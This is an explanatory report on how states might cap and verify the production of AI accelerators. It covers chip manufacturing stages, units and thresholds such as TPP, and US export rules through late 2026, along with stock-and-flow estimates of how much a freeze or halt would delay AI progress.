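# Verified limits on the production of AI chips and their place in wider arms control agreements

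## How AI chips are made and what a production limit would be

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Huawei sells a Chinese line called Ascend. A production limit would be an agreement between states to cap the number of AI chips their factories make in a given period, or the total computing power of those chips, and to let each party check that the others comply. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists. The idea comes from researchers who think AI may advance faster than anyone can make it safe. They have looked to naval and nuclear arms control to see how rivals limited a dangerous technology without trusting each other.

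### Why the number of chips matters

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that processes a huge body of text or other data and adjusts billions of numerical settings to improve the model's outputs. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. "Compute" can mean either the rate at which hardware does this arithmetic, measured in operations per second, or the total amount done, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

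The Nvidia H100, a common yardstick, performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Under realistic but favourable conditions, 16 H100s would need about two years to complete 10^24 operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times as many operations. Sixteen thousand H100s would complete 10^24 operations in less than a day if the work divided perfectly among them, though in practice it does not quite do so. A developer who wants a large model within weeks therefore needs thousands of chips at once.

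Developers have increased their computing power mostly by spending more and building bigger clusters of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months over thirteen years, a 350-million-fold increase, while the performance that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. A limit on the number of chips would matter far less if better chips had accounted for all of that growth. Inference, the running of trained models, also takes a large share of compute. The same paper cites a 2021 figure from Amazon's cloud business, which put inference at 90% of its machine-learning workload. A shortage of new chips would therefore affect how many people can use AI as well as how large the next model can be.

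The paper also makes the standard case for why governments should look at hardware. The technical inputs to AI are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm almost for free, and nobody can withdraw it once it has been published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical goods, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that follow from this or from how the industry has developed. Large clusters are detectable, because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can stop others from using it. They are quantifiable, because people can count them and measure their speed. Finally, a handful of companies control several key steps in making them.

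A production limit would rely mostly on the ability to count chips and on the small number of suppliers. Inspectors would monitor chips where they are made, so they would have less need to search for where they ended up. Sastry and colleagues caution, however, that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, that some narrow models with dangerous uses need little compute, and that developers may learn to spread training over many small sites. Chips are still easier to count and control than data or algorithms, but a ceiling on chips restrains only one input to AI.

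### From a design to a working data centre

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Google design an accelerator's circuits in software, then send the files to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. At the design stage there are no chips to count, and the files are as easy to copy as any algorithm.

The foundry makes chips from the design in a factory called a fab. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines, which add material to a thin silicon disc, called a wafer, and remove material from it. A new fab costs $10–20 billion, most of it for the machines. The most expensive machines, which print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, cost nearly $400 million each.

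Finished wafers are easy to count, but the total is a poor measure of AI chip production. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on the industry, estimates that the four leading American designers of accelerators (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity in 2025. Apple alone probably took more 3-nanometre wafers than those four combined. An inspector who counted the wafers leaving a leading fab would mostly be counting other kinds of chip, and would need to know which design each wafer carried to identify the AI chips.

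Workers then test the wafer and cut it into individual chips, or dies. Epoch AI estimates that the yield, the share of dies that pass testing, is 50 to 85% for advanced processes, and lower for larger dies. A wafer with room for 60 dies would therefore produce between 30 and 51 working ones. Two plants could process the same number of wafers and produce very different numbers of working chips without either one cheating.

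Other factories make the memory. Most leading accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The stacks can be counted, and AI dominates demand for them. The same four designers took about 90% of the world HBM market by value in 2025. But the memory per accelerator has risen from 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H100 to 288 on its B300. Converting a memory total into a number of accelerators therefore requires knowing which models the stacks are going into.

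Processor and memory are joined during advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the plant mounts one or more processor dies and several memory stacks on a shared base that carries the wiring between them. The accelerator first becomes a single object at this stage. Most of the packaging is for AI, and Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. When a package fails, the plant scraps it along with the good dies and memory inside, so inspectors would also need to count the rejects.

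The packaging plant can be on a different continent from the fab. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*, from July 2026, reports that every Nvidia Blackwell die made at TSMC's Arizona plant is still shipped to Taiwan for packaging. To follow one of these chips, an inspector would need records from both plants and from the shipment between them. In arms control, an unbroken record of this kind is called a chain of custody.

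A package that passes final testing is a finished accelerator, with a model name, a rated speed and usually a serial number. Server makers then mount the accelerators on boards, often eight H100s to a server, and add ordinary processors and networking. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* counts the board and final assembly as part of the accelerator, and switches, storage, cooling and power supply as part of the data centre. After installation, the most visible object is the building. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

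Chips take weeks to move between these points, and sometimes sit in stock for much longer. Epoch AI assumes that the fab finishes a wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before it ships. It also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. A treaty body that counted only sales, or only chips installed in data centres, would have missed them.

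### A production limit and its neighbours

A production limit acts on a flow, the new chips that factories add each year. It leaves alone the stock, the chips that people already own, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put at 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The relation between the two is simple bookkeeping:

stock next year = stock this year − chips retired + chips made

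Suppose there is a stock of 20 million AI chips and owners retire a quarter of their chips each year. A ceiling of 5 million new chips a year would keep the stock level. A ceiling of 2 million would reduce it to 17 million after one year and towards 8 million in the long run, while a ceiling of 8 million would let it grow towards 32 million. This treats all chips as equal, although newer ones are a good deal faster. None of these ceilings would require anyone to switch off a chip that is already running.

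Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production and only two would cap it. One of those two, the draft by Scher and colleagues, makes the cap optional. Its governing council may limit annual output to replacing ageing chips and a modest expansion, so that no party builds up capacity it could use for a sprint after leaving the agreement.

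Four other controls come up so often in the same discussions that readers easily confuse them with a limit on production.

| Control | What it restricts | What a checker has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Production limit | New chips made in a period | How many chips the factories turned out |
| Export control | Who may receive chips or chipmaking machines | Where a shipment went, and who uses it |
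| Limit on training runs | Operations spent on training one model | How much training took place in a data centre |
| Rules on chip use | The kinds of work that chips may do | What the chips are doing, day by day |
| Chip registry | Nothing directly; owners report what they hold | Whether the register matches the chips on the floor |

Of these, only export controls are already applied by governments on a large scale. The United States requires licences for certain machines, buyers and end uses, including for foreign-made machines that rely on American technology. These are national rules aimed at another country, which has not agreed to them and gets nothing in return. They can hold down production in that country. IAPS expects China to make only 1–2% as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, and credits the controls on machines. But export controls do not cap world production or the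 output of the state that imposes them. When Washington tightened its rules in April 2025, Nvidia was left with some 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that had already been made and that it could not sell, by Epoch AI's estimate. A production limit would have applied before Nvidia's suppliers made them.

Limits on training runs restrict what people do with chips after they are made, which a production limit alone does not. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for anything above 10^22. To enforce this, inspectors must examine what happens inside data centres, where companies keep their secrets. The draft would also regulate use, for instance by restricting the data links between chips so that a cluster can run existing models but cannot easily train large new ones. Its registry would list the location, type and quantity of chips in every cluster above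 a small size, with serial numbers where they exist, and each state would update its list at least every 90 days. Such a registry and a production count would support each other, since new chips could be registered at the factory.

### How states check one another

In arms control, verification means checking whether the other side is keeping its promises. It usually starts with declarations, in which each party reports what it has and where. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their large warships with their tonnages. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of the arms they had declared.

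Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find at the site. The nearest precedent for a chip factory is probably the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because it involved watching production sites. For thirteen years, inspectors could monitor the gates of designated plants that had once made the banned missiles, and could weigh and sometimes x-ray any departing vehicle large enough to hold one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests similar on-site inspections to confirm that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips.

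To monitor undeclared sites, states rely on their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which treaties call national technical means. Several nuclear treaties forbid the parties from interfering with them. A satellite can spot a large fab under construction, but it cannot show how many of the wafers inside carry AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that a chip's function is hard to tell from its appearance, though they think that AI chips can, for now, be easily distinguished from phone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. An inspector has to examine the chips up close to do this.

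No verification system catches every violation, and negotiators do not normally require it to. The usual test is whether it would reveal a serious violation early enough for the other parties to respond. Both parts of this test are difficult to apply to chips. A few hundred accelerators missing from an output of millions would change little today, while a few hundred thousand would amount to a large hidden programme. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, so a diversion too small to matter in the first year of an agreement could be serious by the fifth. Inspectors would also have some time, but not much, to detect a diversion, since about ten weeks pass between finishing a wafer and shipping the accelerator.

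### The position in late 2026

No state has an international obligation to limit its production of AI chips, and the talks that governments have made public are about other things. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories want to protect supply from disruption and stop theft and smuggling, aims that if anything point away from a limit on production. The most concrete item between Washington and Beijing was a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Senior officials discussed it in September, but it was still not operational by mid-November.

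The politics are not promising either. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. Even the AI industry executive who had proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

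If governments had the political will, negotiators would have to decide whether to limit chips, wafers, memory or computing power, and at what level to set the ceiling. They would need to know how much a ceiling on new chips would slow AI down when some 20 million are already in use, and which countries would have to join before it had any effect. They would also need to know whether inspectors could confirm a declared factory's output without exposing its trade secrets, and whether anyone could find a hidden factory. Civilian customers want the same chips, so some buyers would have to accept fewer than they wanted. The parties would need to know what they could do about a member that cheated or withdrew, and how long they would have to do it. They would also have to choose between a separate treaty on chip production and one that also governs how the chips are used.

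## What would be counted and how the limit would be set

Negotiators would have to choose a unit for the limit, and producers could still increase anything that unit didn't measure. Suppose a treaty let a country make one million accelerators a year. Its factories could switch from Nvidia's H200, which performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, to the newer B200, which by Nvidia's figures performs about 2,250 trillion. The country would then more than double the computing power it adds each year while making the same number of accelerators. Much of the gain comes from putting two large dies in each B200 package, which would still count as one accelerator.

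### Possible units

| Unit | What a producer could still increase |
|---|---|
| Finished chips | The speed and memory of each chip, and the number of dies inside it |
| Total computing power of new chips | Memory speed, links between chips, and software that keeps the chips busy |
| Wafer starts on advanced processes | The share of wafers used for AI, the yield, and the computing power of each die |
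| HBM stacks | The size and speed of each stack, and chips that use other memory |
| Packaging capacity | The computing power in each package, and packaging by methods outside the treaty |

A cap on wafers would probably be the loosest limit, because the leading AI chip designers use only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers. If all advanced wafer production were frozen, TSMC could give AI customers the capacity that now goes to phones and laptops. With enough memory and packaging, AI chip output could then rise almost tenfold. Counting only the wafers that carry AI dies would prevent that shift, but better yields and smaller transistors would still increase the computing power from each wafer.

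High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging leave less room for switching production to AI, because AI already uses most of both. But each unit keeps improving. An HBM stack holds 16 gigabytes on Nvidia's H100 and 36 on its B300, and a packaging plant at its limit could mount faster dies. Designers can also do without HBM, as Groq did in its early inference chips, which keep their data in memory on the processor die.

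Total computing power comes closest to what the parties want to limit, but it omits how quickly data reaches the processor, which determines how much of its rated arithmetic speed a chip can use. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) find measures that compare arithmetic with memory operations too complex and variable to be the main trigger of a rule, and would keep them for secondary checks. Their reasoning concerns limits on training, but it also applies to limits on chip production. A workable treaty would probably set its ceiling in computing power, count accelerators as they leave the packaging plant, and add up their rated speeds. Inspectors could then compare the total with the number of HBM stacks used.

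### Which chips count

Phones and laptops can also do some AI arithmetic, so a treaty needs a test for which chips fall under the ceiling. The most developed one is in American export law and dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

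MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score at both lengths. If the scores at different lengths differ, the highest one counts. The exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on the chip.

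Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies that use three-dimensional transistors. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory chips. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers memory outside the package as well as HBM, so a designer cannot lower the figure by moving memory elsewhere on the board.

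For the H200, whose published speed already includes the factor of 2, the results are:

- TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824
- Performance density = 15,824 ÷ 814 mm² = 19.4
- Memory bandwidth = 4,800 gigabytes per second

*BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (Cleary Trade Watch, 2025) sets out two tests for the strictest control category. A chip falls into it with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The second test is there because designers might split a large processor into small ones. If Nvidia cut an H200 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 3,956, but the density would still be 19.4 and all four would remain controlled.

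The natural unit for a ceiling is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's TPP divided by that of an H100. An H200 counts as exactly one because it has the same processor as an H100, but its larger and faster memory lets it do noticeably more work when running large models. The TPP test also covers some consumer products, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has a TPP of about 5,300.

The formula depends on figures from the designer, who may lie. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries struggle to detect this. Contracts may bar a foundry from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file. An outside packaging firm may also later build the dies into a product above the threshold. Earlier guidance told foundries to be suspicious of products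 with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but the bureau concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the threshold.

The bureau therefore turned to features that are easier to verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging firm. Under the 2025 rule, officials presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the companies involved can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the bureau has approved the designer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the bureau narrowed the ways to rebut it. A treaty could likewise count every large die made with an advanced process towards the limit until its maker shows that it is not a data-centre chip.

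### Designs just under the line

Nvidia's products for China show how engineers respond to a published threshold. The American controls of October 2022 applied to chips that combined a high processing score with data links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then released the H800, which kept the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but cut its links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The slower links were not much of a handicap, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the test on links and adopted the thresholds for TPP and density. The bureau later wrote that it had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training.

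Nvidia then made the H20. Its 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second give a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. A lower control category began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20 fell just short of both thresholds. Its memory bandwidth, which the thresholds did not cover, was 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's. The H20 was therefore weak for training but rather good for inference. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, because of its memory and link speeds.

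Under a production treaty, designers would have a stronger motive to keep chips just below the line, since those chips would not count toward the ceiling at all. A low line would help, because any chip below it would be a poor substitute for a real accelerator. A ceiling on total computing power would also help, because each chip would count in proportion to its speed and its maker would gain nothing by slowing it down slightly.

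The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would let American companies sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best that Chinese factories make in commercial quantities. The bureau would use a yearly intelligence assessment to set limits on TPP, density, link speed and memory bandwidth. The committee also worried about large numbers of chips just below the threshold, so it proposed capping China's total computing power, from domestic production and imports together, at 10% of America's.

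The proposal is meant to keep an American lead, and China would have no part in setting the numbers. But it combines a limit on the quality of each chip with a limit on the total, which a treaty might also need to do. Because the 10% limit is relative to American computing power, China's allowance would double if the United States doubled its own, and the world total could grow indefinitely.

### Freezes, quotas and permits

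Suppose the world produces 10 million H100-equivalents a year. A freeze would hold output there. After five years, a quota that fell by 20% a year would allow 3.3 million, while a cap that rose by 20% a year would allow 24.9 million. The choice of unit can matter more than the choice among these limits. If the freeze applied to the number of chips instead of their total computing power, and the average chip became 30% faster each year, factories would be producing the equivalent of 37 million H100s a year by then, well above what the rising cap would allow.

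A freeze at "current" output also rewards anyone who expands before the baseline date. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a similar worry when it rejected a six-month delay to its 2022 controls, partly because Chinese buyers could have used the time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and computer parts. Negotiators would do better to choose a baseline year that ended before talks began.

The number would also need revising as algorithms improve. For training thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts lower the figure when a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. They cite the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can update the computing threshold without full parliamentary approval. A declining quota would already make some of this correction. Letting a panel cut a national production quota would be harder to negotiate, since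 each cut would cost some government's factories money.

Tradable permits would fix the total and let producers buy and sell shares of it, as companies do in carbon markets. Production would move to the factories that could make best use of a permit. But a rich state could legally buy a decisive lead over its rivals, so the parties to a treaty would probably want to limit how many permits each state could hold.

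They could also make production conditional on tracking. A factory that refused to let inspectors track its chips would have a quota of zero, which gives producers a reason to admit inspectors. This condition can be added to any of the other forms of limit. The January 2026 export rule has a similar default. If an exporter neither supplies the required certifications nor commits to supplying them before export, officials presume that they should refuse the licence.

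### Dividing the total

Suppose that countries A, B and C now make 8 million, 1.5 million and 0.5 million H100-equivalents a year, and agree on a total of 9 million. Their quotas, in millions, would be:

| Method | A (now 8) | B (now 1.5) | C (now 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shares of present output | 7.2 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| Negotiated ratio of 5:3:1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Equal quotas nominally favour C most, because it could make six times as much as now, while A would have to idle more than half its capacity. If B and C lacked the factories to fill their larger quotas, the three would make only 5 million between them. With tradable permits, A could get back to 7 million by paying B and C for the 4 million permits they could not use.

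Setting limits as shares of present output favours A. Every country cuts by the same 10%, so A keeps its lead of sixteen to one over C for as long as the agreement lasts. The real gap between the United States and China is wider, and on IAPS's forecast for 2026 this method would entitle China to one or two chips for every hundred American ones. It is hard to see why Beijing would sign. Even the House committee's 10% is several times higher, although it measures total computing power and includes imports.

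A negotiated ratio, like the one for warships in 1922, depends on what each side could do without an agreement. At 5:3:1, B gets as much as it would under equal quotas, and A's extra 2 million comes out of C's share. Negotiation favours a country like B, which is behind but could build up quickly if the talks failed, while C has little to bargain with.

All three methods require agreement on which country's quota each chip counts against. If a company in California designs a processor, a foundry in Taiwan makes it and a data centre in Malaysia installs it, any of the three governments might have to count it against its quota. America's "present output" is much larger if chips are assigned to the designer's home country than if they are assigned to the country where they are made.

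### The American rule of January 2026

One national rule already contains a ratio of this kind. Since 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to export the H200 and comparable chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published, which excludes new designs tailored to the thresholds.

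The volume limit for each product is that the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped since launch to American customers for use in the United States. Every chip of one model has the same TPP, so China and Macau can receive at most one chip for every two shipped to these American customers. The allowance grows with American sales and does not shrink when American owners retire their chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the limit would permit exports of just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese fabs were expected to make in the year.

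Before export, an independent, US-headquartered laboratory must review every shipment to China. It confirms the chips' TPP, memory and link speeds, and may do so by testing a representative sample. The exporter, not the laboratory, supplies the sales figures behind the 50% limit, and the bureau can check them. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers. Tang and Tran doubt that officials can enforce the conditions on end use once the chips are in China.

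The approvals came close to the estimated ceiling, but deliveries lagged. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. That total includes AMD's MI325X, which has its own allowance. Yet AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in mid-July a senior official told Congress H200 exports had so far been "minimal". China's own import approvals required each buyer to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

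A treaty would have to specify whether a chip counts when it is made, sold, shipped or delivered. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* puts Nvidia's sales of these chips in the previous quarter at $2.4 billion and reports that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The two figures cannot describe the same chips, because the price would then be $4,000 each, a fraction of the usual one.

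The January policy seems to have survived, since the Commerce Department still cited it as the basis for H200 decisions when the licensing figures came out in November. A further rule, which took effect on 19 November, counts computing power across whole data centres. Morrison Foerster explain that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, or group of linked ones, that they know will provide companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s, which matches the formula (12 million / 15,824 = 758). The threshold may still change, as the bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

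## How far a limit on new chips would slow AI

A limit on production would change the number of chips in use only gradually, because chips already in data centres would keep running. It would take even longer to affect AI if better algorithms let each chip do more, or if developers moved chips from serving users to training new models.

### Stock and flow

If owners retire a fixed share r of the stock S each year and factories add P new chips, then:

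S next year = (1 − r) × S + P

The numbers in this first example are only illustrative. The world starts with 20 million chips, owners retire 10% of them a year, and factories make 15 million a year. Under a freeze on output, 18 million of the original chips survive the first year and 15 million new ones join them, which makes 33 million. Repeating the step gives these totals, in millions:

| Production | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
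|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 18 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Freeze at 15 million a year | 33 | 44.7 | 55.2 |
| Output doubles yearly (15, 30, 60) | 33 | 59.7 | 113.7 |

After three years, the world has about half as many chips as it would have had without the freeze, but nearly three times as many as when the freeze began.

The stock stops growing only when owners retire as many chips as factories make. This happens when r × S = P, so the stock rises towards P ÷ r, here 15 million ÷ 0.1 = 150 million. The remaining gap shrinks by 10% a year:

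S after t years = 150 − 130 × 0.9^t (in millions)

After ten years the stock would be about 105 million and still rising. To keep it at the original 20 million, negotiators would have to set the ceiling at 2 million chips a year, a cut of 87%. When production is this large compared with the stock, a freeze on production still allows years of growth in the stock.

### The same calculation with current figures

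Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. New capacity would therefore keep coming online for some months after a halt in production.

The stock is much larger now. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, sales would rise from 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to 33 million in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million at the end of the year. A separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from November 2026, is that total capacity grows 2.6 times in a year, which would give 52 million. Both totals are extrapolations.

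Chip lifetimes are less certain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan at three to six years, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the exact figure is disputed. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because most of the stock is too new for retirements to matter much. By its count, the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, made up 77% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2024, after only about two years of shipping.

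A constant retirement rate therefore fits the present stock badly, and it is better to follow the chips by age. Suppose each one lasts five years. Of the 53 million H100-equivalents, companies sold about 7 million before 2025, 13 million in 2025 and 33 million in 2026. Only the first group will have gone by the end of 2029. The table shows what happens in five cases, in millions of H100-equivalents:

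| From 2027 onwards | Made in 2027–2029 | Stock at end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Production halts | 0 | 46 |
| Freeze on total computing power made | 99 | 145 |
| No limit, but spending on chips stays flat | 171 | 217 |
| Freeze on the number of chips made | 272 | 318 |
| No limit, and output grows 2.5 times a year | 804 | 850 |

The flat-spending case uses Epoch AI's estimate that the same money buys about 30% more computing power each year. The case that freezes the number of chips uses the growth in performance per chip since 2015, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts at a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that pace continued, a treaty that limited only the number of chips would allow faster growth in computing power than flat spending with no treaty. The pace may not continue, because part of the gain came from doing arithmetic with shorter numbers, which can't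 be shortened much further.

How much a freeze achieves depends on what the industry would have done without it. If the trend of growth by 2.5 times a year would otherwise have continued, a freeze on computing power removes 83% of the chips that would have existed at the end of 2029. If spending would have stayed flat, the freeze removes a third. The trend may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI data centres and chips to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and thinks keeping up the leading developers' recent growth would eventually require an economic transformation.

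Under a halt, the stock would hardly change at first, then fall very quickly. If chips last five years, it would be 33 million at the end of 2030 and zero a year later. Under a freeze on computing power, it would level off at 165 million, or five years' production.

Owners would probably keep chips longer if they couldn't easily replace them. They retire working chips in large part because newer ones do more for the same electricity, with leading chips becoming about 40% more efficient each year. When supply was tight in 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%, and higher rental prices make old chips more worth keeping. If owners kept their chips for eight years instead of five, the stock under a freeze would level off at 264 million.

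Developers can also stop using a chip for frontier training long before they retire it. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across chip designs. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Better chips kept arriving in large numbers during the period studied, so these times might well be longer under a production limit.

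### Better algorithms on the same chips

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same result with less computing power, by improving the model's design, the training method or the data. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today and methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run with the same result will need about 33,000 chips next year.

Estimates differ widely on how fast the cost of developing a model of a given ability falls. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a figure of about three times a year. Another estimate is about six times a year, with wide uncertainty. Estimates for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the computing power needed to match an existing model, run from 16 to 60 times a year. Catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier because followers can copy published methods and train on the outputs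 of stronger models.

| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after 1 year for a run that takes 100,000 now | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| 6 times | 17,000 | 2,800 |
| 16 times | 6,300 | 390 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 |

Given how quickly developers catch up to existing AI capabilities, no plausible limit on chip production would keep those capabilities out of reach for long, because the chips would already be in thousands of buildings. A limit is more likely to delay capabilities that nobody has reached yet.

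On the lowest estimate, methods improve threefold each year, so the "effective" stock of chips at the end of 2029 would be 27 times its actual size. The effective stock is the number of H100-equivalents that would have been needed to do the same work with the methods of 2026. Even after a halt, the remaining 46 million H100-equivalents would be equivalent to 1.2 billion, 23 times the starting stock. A freeze on computing power would give an effective stock of 3.9 billion, and growth of 2.5 times a year would give 23 billion.

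On that last path, the world would take a little over two years to reach the level it would reach in three years under the freeze. By the end of 2029, the freeze would have delayed AI developers by about eleven months, and a halt by about seventeen. If spending would have stayed flat without the freeze, the delay would be only about three months. A longer limit would cause a longer delay, but these delays are short for such a large intervention.

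If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the stock of chips after a halt in production would be worth 9.9 billion, more than twice the figure for a freeze at the lower rate of improvement. The disagreement about how fast algorithms improve matters more here than the choice between freezing production and stopping it.

All of this assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same pace with fewer chips, which is probably wrong. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes computing power as essential for these experiments as well as for large-scale training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training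 runs that produced its models. A March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* used new evidence from the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs took a minority of research spending.

These figures show where developers spend compute, but they don't measure how much progress developers would lose with less. Developers might drop their least useful experiments first, or learn more from small ones. But the effect could still be large. If a freeze reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to twofold, the effective stock at the end of 2029 would be 1.2 billion instead of 3.9 billion. A halt that didn't slow progress would also result in about 1.2 billion.

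Research may also be coming to depend more on chips. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision) had recently been doubling roughly every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay. A laboratory that relies on these agents needs chips for work its staff used to do, so a chip shortage would slow it more directly. But if the agents become good enough to find large algorithmic gains, the existing chips might be enough to run them.

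Models trained with a fixed amount of computing power keep getting better, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It would also ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help to enforce these bans. The bans are far more intrusive than a limit on chip production, and it is hard to see how such a limit alone could replace them.

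### Moving chips from users to training

Even the largest training runs use a small share of the world's chips. The largest run known to Epoch AI took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, 64,000 of them could finish that run in three months. Those 64,000 chips are about 0.1% of a stock of 53 million.

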